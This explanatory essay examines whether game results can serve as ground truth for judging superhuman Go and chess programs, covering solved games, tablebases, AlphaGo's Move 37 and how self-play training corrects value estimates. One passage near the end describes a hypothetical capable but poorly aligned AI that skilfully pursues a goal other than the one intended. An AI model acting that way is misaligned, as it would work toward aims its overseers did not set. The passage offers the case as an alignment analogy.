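# Game results as ground truth for systems that play better than humans

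## Results, perfect play and what it means to solve a game

Computer programs now score better than the best humans at chess and Go in ordinary play. Nobody has completely worked out either game, so a judge cannot simply look up the right move, which makes the strongest programs hard to assess. Suppose a program plays a move that every strong commentator calls a mistake, and then wins. We can't tell from the win alone whether the commentators misjudged the move or were right and the opponent later made a worse mistake.

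One way to judge a system that plays better than humans is to ignore expert opinion and look at who wins. This treats the result as ground truth, meaning a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion and can be used to check a judgement. Whether this works depends on what a result is evidence of. Some fairly simple mathematics helps answer that, as do the few games for which someone has computed the result of perfect play.

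### How the rules assign a result

In chess and Go the players take turns, both see the whole board, and there are no dice or hidden cards. Game theorists call these games of perfect information. The rules assign each finished game a result, either a win for one side and a loss for the other or a draw. In chess, a player wins by checkmating the opponent or when the opponent resigns. The game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Players can also draw by agreement, by repeating the position, or under the fifty-move rule, which applies once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

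Go players place stones on the points of a grid and capture their opponent's stones by completely surrounding them. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) uses the Chinese rules as written. Two passes in a row end the game, and each player then counts their own stones plus the empty points in regions that only their stones border. White, who moves second, gets extra points called komi, and a draw is impossible if the komi includes a half point.

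The rules of chess and Go also prevent endless games. In chess, the fifty-move rule does this if one treats the draw as automatic. In Go, superko does this by banning moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position, since a board has a finite number of positions.

### Why every position has a value

*The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) sets out the theorem that in any finite game of this kind, either one side has a strategy that wins against any play, or each side has one that guarantees at least a draw. A strategy here is a complete plan, with a reply to anything the opponent might do.

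A very small game shows why. White moves first and can play a or b. The table lists every way the game can go.

| White | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | – | draw |
| a | d | g | White wins |
| a | d | h | Black wins |
| b | e | – | White wins |
| b | f | – | Black wins |

The game can be solved by working backward from the last decision. After a and d, White can choose g and win, so that position is a win for White. One move earlier, Black can answer a with c and draw, or with d and lose. Black prefers c, so a leads to a draw. If White plays b instead, Black can choose f and win, so b loses for White. White should therefore play a, and the game is a draw.

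The same steps work on a tree of any size. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) applies them to a real game as three rules. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If no move does that but at least one leads to a draw, the position is drawn. Otherwise it is lost. The rules of the game determine the result of every finished position. Böck's rules then determine the results of the positions one move earlier, and because the game is finite, repeating this eventually reaches the starting position.

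The backward procedure computes the game-theoretic value of a position, which is the result it leads to when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play means choosing, in every position, a move that keeps this value. These definitions refer to each other, but they aren't circular, because the procedure doesn't require knowing beforehand which moves are perfect.

Hamkins notes that "chess is a draw" could mean that neither side can force a win, or that each side has a plan that guarantees at least a draw. The second claim sounds stronger, but by the theorem the two are equivalent.

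The value is a coarse measure. In a lost position every legal move counts as perfect, because none can make the value worse. A win in three moves has the same value as a win in five hundred, so Böck had to add a separate search to find the fastest win or the slowest loss. A player can also win without playing perfectly. In the small game above, suppose White plays b and Black carelessly replies e. White wins, but b was still a mistake because it put White in a lost position.

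### Three grades of solved game

The backward procedure is easy to describe and, for a large game, hopeless to carry out in full. Researchers therefore grade a solution by how much of it somebody has proved. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, give the usual three grades:

- A game is ultra-weakly solved if there is a proof of the starting position's value but no known strategy for achieving it. Hex is a win for the first player, yet on large boards nobody knows how to win it.
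- It is weakly solved if there is also a known strategy that secures the value from the start.
- It is strongly solved if the value is available for every position that can arise.

Connect Four belongs in the top grade. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. Two researchers solved the game independently in 1988, and Böck has since computed a table giving win, draw or loss for every position. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core. The first player wins by starting in the centre, and with best play on both sides the game lasts 41 plies (single moves by either player). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses an exact solver of this kind as the ground truth for testing learning programs.

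Checkers is weakly solved, and perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to tabulate, so Schaeffer and colleagues computed backwards to find the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, some 39 trillion of them, and searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached positions in that database. A weak solution can leave out much of the game because proving that a player can draw requires only one good move for that player in each position, though the proof must cover every reply by the opponent.

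Suppose, for example, that Black starts with 09-13, where the numbers name squares. If White answers 22-17, Black has one legal move, which leads to a proven draw. White has six other answers, and the team showed that each gives Black at least a draw. White can therefore do no better than 22-17, so 09-13 is a draw with perfect play. The team did not need to find out whether any of the six other answers would lose for White. They also had to show that Black's other first moves could not win. The proof needed 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

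Othello followed in 2023 and was also weakly solved as a draw. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used an existing program, Edax, to guess the values of 2,587 early positions, chosen so that the guesses would imply a draw from the start if all were correct. He then proved every guess correct by solving about 1.5 billion later positions. Much of the computing went into positions where one side already seemed far ahead. Takizawa points out that a proof cannot skip these.

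A weak solution may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but he does not guarantee that it will exploit a blunder, and the checkers proof has the same limitation. Takizawa proposed the name "semi-strong" for a solution that would always find the best move even after an opponent's blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) develops the idea, with Connect Four as one of its test cases.

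### Where chess and Go stand in late 2026

By early December 2026, no one had published a proof of the value of the starting position in chess, or in Go on the standard board. Elon Musk said in September that chess would be entirely solved, as Dornbusch (2026) reported in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. Takizawa thinks that chess may be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and the number for checkers is roughly the square root of that.

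Chess has been completely solved only for endings with few pieces, and the solutions are stored in tables called tablebases. These now cover every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 positions with exactly seven pieces. In one of them, the winning side needs 1,034 plies just to force a decisive capture.

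A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and no complete set of tables exists for even eight. Lichess' *Op1*, announced in February 2026, covers eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Lichess describes the full set as "not on the horizon". Ronald de Man, who designed the seven-piece tables and posts as syzygy, wrote in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* in 2026 that the full set would not arrive soon, "if ever". After generating two of the 2,520 tables required, he was more optimistic about the computing time, but thought the remaining obstacle was finding someone to host about two petabytes of data.

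Researchers have also solved smaller versions of chess. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a version on a five-by-five board is a draw, with a proof short enough for a person to check.

Researchers solve Go one board size at a time. They usually express the value of a board as Black's winning margin under perfect play. To prove that margin, they show that Black wins if komi is half a point below it and White wins if komi is half a point above it. Kharma and Schintke have established the margin for all boards with four to 30 intersections and no more than 18 columns. On a 5×5 board, Black can take all 25 points. On a 5×6 board, which has five more intersections, Black wins by only 4 points.

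On the 4×7 Go board, earlier work found that Black captures everything and wins by 28, but under superko Black wins by 12. Both results are correct because they use different rules. At a critical moment White makes a capture, and Black's natural recapture is forbidden because it would recreate an earlier position. Under the older solver's rules, a pass lifts this ban, so Black can pass, retake and kill White's stones. Under superko the ban remains after a pass, so both sides pass, the game ends and White's stones survive. The value of a position therefore depends on the rules. Under superko it can also depend on how the players reached the position, because earlier positions affect which moves are legal.

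The next square board, 6×6, has not yet been solved. Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving it would take at least 10¹⁴ search steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines, and they found that the work grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added. Nobody can know whether that growth rate holds up to the standard board's 361 points, but if it did, the standard board would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much work as 6×6.

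### Result, value and estimate

People talking about games often confuse the result of a game, the value of a position and an estimate of that value. The result is a matter of record. The value is a mathematical fact, even for positions where nobody knows it, such as the opening position of chess and the empty Go board. Commentators and programs offer estimates in its place.

Tablebases can be used to find games whose result differs from the value of a position the players reached. Lichess gives the example of a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, which reached an ending that was won for White according to the tablebase but finished in a draw. A 2001 game between Korchnoi and Ruslan Ponomariov also reached a won ending for White, and White did win, but only after several errors by both sides. A result that matches the value is therefore not proof that either player played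 perfectly.

Estimates of a position can remain wrong or unsettled for decades, even though its result under perfect play never changes. Grayson (2007) recounts in *the next jump in artificial intelligence* that checkers masters believed for 97 years that White would always win a certain position, until the program Chinook refuted them in less than a second. In a famous 1984 ending between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black reached a position with exactly one drawing move, a bishop move, and according to Lichess it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly.

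Most positions cannot be checked this way. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), Gukesh D was close to losing the ninth game of the 2026 world championship match when Javokhir Sindarov blundered on move 32, which levelled the position. The players agreed a draw nine moves later. The draw is certain, but calling the move a blunder is a judgement about the values of positions. That judgement is very likely sound, but nobody can prove it without tablebases or similar exact calculations. Nor can anyone prove the common opinion that White starts a chess game with a slight advantage. Hamkins reasonably asks what "slight" could mean here, since the value can only be a win, a draw or a loss. A slight advantage can exist in an estimate, or in the average score over many games.

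Current programs form their estimates with two components, a value function and search. The value function takes a position and returns the result to expect from it. In today's strongest programs, it is learned by fitting it at least in part to the results of past games. Before the program chooses a move, search follows possible lines of play some way forward, applies the value function where it stops, and carries the numbers back as in the small game above, taking the best move for White on White's turns and the best for Black on Black's. The amount of search is usually measured by the number of positions examined. Chinook and Edax both use a version called alpha-beta search, which drops any line that provably cannot affect the choice. With ten moves available in each position, looking twelve plies ahead means examining a trillion positions, but alpha-beta needs only about a million in the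 best case. Go programs generally choose which lines to follow in a different way, but they also combine search with a value function.

If a search followed every line to the end of the game, it would return the position's exact value. From a chess opening, almost no lines get that far, so the search returns an estimate, though usually a better one than the value function gives alone. Once few enough pieces remain, a chess program with a tablebase can use the proved value instead.

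## Why expert conventions can mislead a judge

Exact solutions cover so little of chess and Go that people judge most moves by strategic conventions, meaning the rules of thumb, standard openings and verdicts on positions that expert players share. A commentator who calls a move a mistake is usually comparing it with what strong players do in similar positions. That works well for judging weaker players. The case against using it on a player who is stronger than the experts has five steps:

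1. Conventions summarise games between humans.
2. If a convention has a flaw that no human opponent punishes, the flaw leaves no trace in those games.
3. A player stronger than any human will sometimes break a convention for good reason.
4. A judge who scores moves by convention will mark such a move down.
5. So only playing the game to the end can show who was right.

The first four steps hold up fairly well, but the conclusion is too strong. Exhaustive calculation can also show who was right, and playing a game to the end often doesn't show this.

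### Where conventions come from

Go records support the idea that conventions grow out of human games. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024. If rotations and reflections of the board count as the same, the players used only 256 combinations of first two moves, and eight of these account for 90% of the games. The modern rules don't impose this narrow choice. Players learn openings from teachers, books and each other's games and change them when circumstances change. After komi became standard in the early 1950s, for example, White could play less aggressively and Black could no longer play as defensively.

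But conventions don't always follow results. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in a popular opening. Professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable win rate. Beheim gives this as an example of players deferring to prestige, and he cites earlier evidence that they also choose moves because they are popular. Go Seigen may still have been right, since a bad move can have a respectable win rate if opponents don't know how to punish it. Such errors can last a long time, as with the checkers position that masters misjudged for 97 years.

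A convention can also go untested because strong players who follow it rarely play the games that could show it to be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from poker, where professionals once rarely bet much more than the money already in the pot. Weak players sometimes made these "overbets" for no good reason, so strong players came to associate them with bad play. In 2017, a program called Libratus beat top professionals while making enormous overbets, and professionals took up the idea.

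This explains how a flaw can survive, but not how many conventions are flawed. Programs that learned without human games give some idea, because they often arrive at what humans already play. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human corner sequences before it dropped some of them. Beheim reports that the chess program AlphaZero settled on many of the first moves that humans prefer, in roughly the same proportions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 300 years of Go games in which human moves gradually came to match the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rose steeply after 2017, when players gained access to such programs, but the earlier rise can't be due to copying. Human conventions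 seem to have been improving on their own, at least by the program's standards.

### Move 37

The best-known case of a program breaking a convention comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down toward the edge. Players learn to use it only on the third or fourth line, because higher up it lets the opponent take too much territory underneath.

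According to Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have misplaced the stone. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. The professional player Fan Hui explains on Google Arts & Culture that this figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves, so it could estimate how likely an expert was to choose any point. With 36 stones played, someone picking an empty point at random would have had a roughly 1 in 325 chance of choosing the same one. By AlphaGo's estimate, an expert was therefore about thirty times less likely to play the move than someone picking at random.

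The estimate shows how far the move departed from human habits, not whether it was good. AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis calls the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because nobody replayed the game with a more ordinary move 37, and AlphaGo might have won that way too.

Later analysis by other programs is more helpful. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a strong open-source program developed separately from AlphaGo. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

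Lee won his only game of the match, the fourth, after a surprising move of his own, move 78, for which Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 estimate. Two years later, in a forum discussion about checking the move with the program Leela Zero, a strong British amateur wrote that it was not good if Black answered correctly (Uberdude (2018), in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero*). Later analysis supported AlphaGo's move but not Lee's, so a surprising move that leads to a win may still be a mistake that the opponent failed to punish.

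The commentators' first reactions are what we would expect if experts score by convention. But experts can also withhold judgement. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo and was watching from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that he and his coworkers spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go and discussing what the plan could be. This was sensible, but it left them with no verdict on the move. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out a similar problem with methods for explaining an AI system's decisions to an expert. One common definition of such explanations takes for granted that the expert can easily judge the right action, and the paper gives move 37 as a case where this can't be assumed.

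### Openings that professionals revised

Besides playing Move 37, AlphaGo broke conventions about standard openings, and professionals began to copy it. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes several examples.

The most influential of AlphaGo's unconventional moves was the early 3-3 invasion. The 3-3 point is on the third line from both edges of a corner, and a player can invade there to take the corner from an opponent. Players had long considered this a poor choice in the opening because, in the textbook sequence, the invader gets the territory but the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded but left out some of the textbook exchanges. Its corner was slightly less secure as a result, but AlphaGo kept the territory and gave the opponent only moderate influence outside. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the idea in an official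 game.

The old convention may have been right about the textbook sequence as a whole, but it was wrong to rule out the invasion because of what players usually did next. A judge who applied the convention to the first move alone would have marked AlphaGo down for a weakness that its later moves avoided.

Another convention is the proverb that the fourth line from the edge brings influence and the third territory, but the second only defeat. In one game AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which earned it only four points of territory. The stones also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually wore down White's outside influence until AlphaGo was winning. In a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword, AlphaGo often let its opponent build a powerful wall that most players would not have allowed. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, tried this version in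 a tournament game and won.

DeepMind published these examples about its own program, so they are weak evidence of how many conventions AlphaGo overturned. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, thought it had overturned nearly all of them. He said in 2017 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go, as Gobet and Sala (2019) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

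Beheim's figures don't support such a broad claim. He measured how much the mix of first two moves changed from year to year. The rate of change spiked in 2018, then returned to its level before AlphaGo, which means that openings stopped changing so quickly, not that players went back to the old ones. The main families of openings also survived, and a map of games based on their first 50 moves showed no new clusters. Beheim's method is too coarse to detect much about the kind of detail AlphaGo changed, such as which exchanges to leave out of a corner sequence.

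Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviews in *go lives*, says people learned from the programs that a player can break off any standard sequence partway through if the rest of the board makes it worthwhile. They had expected instead to copy a new set of patterns.

### Human play before and after AlphaGo

If AlphaGo exposed real flaws in human conventions, professionals should have improved once they could learn from programs. Researchers need an outside standard to measure that improvement, because every game between humans has one winner and one loser, which keeps the average score at 50% however well everybody plays.

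In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's, based on 10,000 simulated patterns of play. The professional's move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

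The scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose clearly. Shin and colleagues also identified the "novel move" in each game, the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the database. After AlphaGo, novel moves came earlier in the game, and their quality improved more than that of other moves. The table shows average scores relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo, adjusted for the player and the move number.

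| | Other moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before AlphaGo | 0 (baseline) | −0.61 |
| After AlphaGo | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, professionals' moves that departed from all earlier games were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves at the same stage. After AlphaGo, the gap was only about 0.1. This partly supports convention, since professionals who left known paths did slightly worse on average for most of the period, at least according to KataGo, and novelty alone was no advantage even after AlphaGo.

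Perhaps the players had just memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a new sequence, so memorising a reply to each position was hardly feasible. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
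- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from simulated games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo. If players were only repeating sequences they had seen programs play, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Other studies found similar improvements. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, summarise work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves held steady until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment in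 which Korean players who were in the army and had no access to the program didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it more likely that the programs, rather than something else that happened around the same time, caused the improvement.

Shin and colleagues' study uses a Go program, KataGo, to score professionals' play. A professional who has absorbed KataGo's general preferences will score better without copying its moves, even where KataGo is wrong. The tests for memorisation can't rule this out. The study shows that professionals moved closer to KataGo's way of judging positions. Concluding that they got better at Go requires trusting KataGo's judgement, and the main reason to trust it is that programs like it beat everyone.

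For the same reason, professionals adopting a move isn't strong evidence that it is better. Go Seigen's remark was enough to make professionals stop playing a move with a decent record, and a program that beats everyone has even more prestige than he did. Some of the revised openings may only be fashionable. Top players don't follow programs blindly, though. According to Morse, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, has sometimes told viewers that a move KataGo recommends is an error and that a different one is correct.

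Given the 40% figure, a judge who scored KataGo by its agreement with professionals would fault it on about 60% of the moves in this study, even though many of the differences were probably tiny.

### Conventions that suit human players

A convention can fall out of use without having been wrong. Several moves may keep the game-theoretic value of a position, so an old opening may be exactly as good as the one that replaced it. Morse says that when strong Go programs play each other, they often make mistakes of about a tenth of a point, and that different moves may all lead to a win by half a point. A program still has to pick one, and players who copy its choice may abandon a move that was just as good.

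This is a good defence of the old move, but if the two moves are equally good, a judge who marks the new one down for being unconventional is still wrong.

Conventions are easier to defend when the player is human, because the best move for someone who can calculate everything may be a bad choice for someone who can't. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18.5 points. He lost the first game and won the other two. In the second game he chose a long standard corner sequence to fill up space and leave KataGo less room to catch up, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse says Shin had already learned the correct replies by studying with KataGo.

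Shin Jinseo won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave up about seven points of his head start. Morse thinks much of this was deliberate, with Shin accepting small losses to simplify the game. Those losses may have improved his chances, since the complications he avoided would have favoured KataGo, but a judge comparing each move with perfect play would count them as mistakes.

Some conventions also reflect what the player wants from a game. Dharna and colleagues interviewed Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, about a program that often used an all-in opening when playing as Germany. He suspects that experienced players could improve their average results by copying it. He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. He says that humans learn to avoid such risks as they gain experience,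 and their results become more consistent. Avoiding them may be a reasonable convention for a player who values consistency, even if it lowers the average score.

Before marking a move down, a judge has to know who is playing and what they are trying to achieve. A convention that is good advice for a professional is weak evidence of what a much stronger program should do in the same position.

### Endgame verdicts that calculation overturned

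Computers can sometimes prove that experts misjudged a chess ending. For more than a century, chess authorities thought that a defender with a lone knight could often draw against two bishops by reaching a setup near the corner that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the value of every position with these pieces and found that the bishops generally win, even against that setup, although this can take up to 66 moves.

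Although the experts were wrong about what the bishops could achieve without a move limit, their old verdict still gave the likely result of some tournament games. In the hardest cases, the win takes so long that the defender can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule.

Larger tablebases have overturned other verdicts. *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* (Silver, 2022) describes a study, a composed puzzle in which White must find a draw. The solution ends with Black's rook capturing White's queen, which leaves White in stalemate. Earlier analysts had argued about an alternative third move but accepted the ending. Eight-piece tables computed by Marc Bourzutschky show that Black wins with either of two other rook moves instead of the capture. Taking a queen is so natural that people had apparently not considered anything else.

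Silver also gives a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black could force checkmate in 370 moves. Only one first move wins. A strong chess program with six-piece tablebases found that move after a minute on a modern laptop, but rated Black only slightly better. In another position, White needs 273 accurate moves to reach a clearly winning position. The king has to walk around the back of the pawns, down the board, and all the way back.

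Game results would probably never have exposed errors like these. If human players had reached the 370-move position a thousand times, hardly any could have found the whole win, so the game record would have supported a convention that the position was drawn. Even two strong programs might well have drawn it. It took exhaustive calculation to find the right answer.

This is why the fifth step of the argument goes too far. If human opinion is unreliable, a judge needs a check that doesn't depend on it, but that check doesn't have to be a game result. A proof is better where one exists. Game results matter in the rest of chess and Go because there is usually no proof.

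## How the final result corrects a learning program

Game results also shape how a program learns to play. The strongest programs improve by self-play, which means learning from games against themselves or their earlier versions. The program picks the moves for both sides using its own estimates, but the rules decide the result. A loss counts as a loss even if it rated its position highly, so the result is an outside check on the program's estimates.

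A program that only adjusts its estimates to agree with its own search, and never reaches the end of a game, can fail to learn anything about Go. If it starts by rating every position at 0.5, an even chance of winning, its search finds only positions rated 0.5 and returns 0.5 as well. The estimates already agree perfectly, so the program leaves them unchanged.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, is a good example because it started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes a position and returns two things. One is a list of probabilities, p, which predicts the move the program will choose after searching. The other is the value estimate, v, which predicts who will win. Training repeats four steps:

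1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a new position, gets v for that position from the network, and averages it into the ratings of the moves that led there. At every branch, the simulation takes the move with the best sum of its average rating so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that p favours and shrinks as simulations try the move more often.
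2. Good moves attract more simulations than bad ones. The share of simulations that each move received therefore gives an improved list of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from π.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program stores z with every position from that game, seen from the side of the player to move.
4. The training software adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

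The adjustments reduce a single number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If v is 0.4 and the player to move goes on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. With v at −0.9, the term would be 0.01. Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than small ones.

The second term penalises the network for failing to predict the search's move probabilities. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the search gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the network gives each move 0.5, this term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the network also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

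The third term keeps all the network's adjustable weights (θ) small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. The constant c is 0.0001, and nothing in the term is specific to Go.

Only the first term contains z, so the move predictor p never learns directly from the result. z corrects v, the corrected v changes which moves the search favors, and p then learns to predict those moves. Near the end of a game, the search can also reach finished positions, where it uses the result that the rules assign instead of v.

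DeepMind also used game results to decide which network should generate the training games. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far to replace it. If the two were equally strong, the new network would pass by luck only about 2% of the time.

To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it rated as clearly lost. The result z of those games depended on the program's own evaluation, so training on a mistaken resignation could have reinforced the mistake. DeepMind therefore turned resignation off in 10% of the games and played them to the end. The team set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games the program could have won.

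### How errors disappear

Suppose a program rates a lost position at 0.7, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. The program plays a game from that position and loses, so the result, z, is 0. If each result moves the estimate halfway toward z, the estimate falls to 0.35. After a second loss it falls to 0.175, and after a third to about 0.09.

Real training takes much smaller steps and adjusts weights that affect every position, so correcting the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for similar ones. But the program still doesn't need anyone to tell it that the position is bad or explain why.

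The correction is noisy because the program plays both sides and can blunder on either. If the side with the winning position blunders and loses the next game, z = 1 and the estimate jumps from 0.175 to about 0.59. With small steps and many games, the estimate settles near the program's winning rate against itself from that position, which can differ from the game-theoretic value. As the program improves, it will win fewer games from lost positions, and its winning rate should move closer to the game-theoretic value.

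Waiting for the end of the game may not be the most accurate way to learn. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* tests a method that sets the target for each position by looking one move ahead and taking the best estimate available to the player to move. It uses an actual result only when a move ends the game. Correct values can then spread backward from finished positions, much as they do in solving a small game. In Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, this method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which learns from the results of whole games in the same way. This was true even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. One likely reason is that a single late blunder changes z for every earlier position in the game. Both methods still use the rules to determine who won.

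A wrong estimate can also help correct itself. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) imagines a program that combines a strong search with a value function that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. The program would skilfully steer games toward the positions it rated highly, but this wouldn't help it win. He offers it as the Go equivalent of a capable but poorly aligned AI system, which is good at achieving something other than its intended goal.

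AlphaGo Zero could pursue its own evaluation errors on a small scale. If v, the network's estimate of a position's value, is too high for a bad position, the search favors moves that lead to it. Training games then pass through that position, the side that steered toward it loses, and training on those results lowers v. The better the search is at reaching overvalued positions, the sooner game results reveal the errors.

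AlexMennen credits much of this correction to the search, which can reveal that a position's rating doesn't fit the ratings of the positions that follow. This only helps if the later ratings are more accurate. If a program rates every position at 0.5, its ratings are useless, but a search can find nothing wrong with them because they are consistent. The results of finished games have to correct at least some of the ratings.

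### How errors survive

Now suppose the program makes the opposite mistake in a second position, rating it at 0.2 although it is won. The program avoids this position whenever another choice looks better, so no training game passes through it and there is no z to correct the estimate. After a million games the estimate may still be 0.2, unless corrections to similar positions improve it.

DeepMind took some precautions against this. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose its move at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of simulations it had received, so it sometimes tried moves it didn't consider best. It also mixed random noise into p at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that any move had some chance of being explored. After move 30, it always played the move with the most simulations.

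*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and varies its moves only early on, so it often reaches the end of a game before exploring many of the later positions, deep in the game tree. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, stable self-play required slow training on a very large number of games and quite a lot of tuning.

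Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found errors of this kind in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check a program's estimate for every legal position. After they trained AlphaZero to play the game perfectly, its value function was still wrong about many positions, and sometimes confidently predicted a loss where the player to move could win. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In many of the misjudged positions, the network's move predictor still chose the winning move. Nobody could have found these errors from the program's game results, which were already as good as possible.

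Starting games from badly judged positions should help if unvisited positions are the problem. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*. For each position in a finished game, they took the squared difference between the program's evaluation and the final result, and averaged it over that position and all later ones. They kept a list of the positions with the largest averages and started some new games from them. They also added positions that came up only in the search, using a network to estimate how large the average would be. Once the program had replayed a position often enough to judge it well, the position's average shrank and the program returned to it less often.

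Tsai and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, where it gained an average of 77 Elo points over ordinary AlphaZero training. Elo ratings are fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their scores against each other, and a 77-point lead means winning about 61% of games. The team also used the method to continue training an already strong 9×9 Go program. Its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, whereas ordinary training brought no improvement.

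The method can't help with a position that never comes up in the games or the search. Self-play can therefore leave even a very strong program with blind spots that a hostile opponent may find.

### Learning from human games and from self-play

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours it played mainly to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and influence. It was late to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although humans learn them early.

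To compare this with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on human games from KGS, an online Go server. The targets for p were the moves the humans had played, and the targets for v were the results of their games, so this network also learned from results, as the self-play network did.

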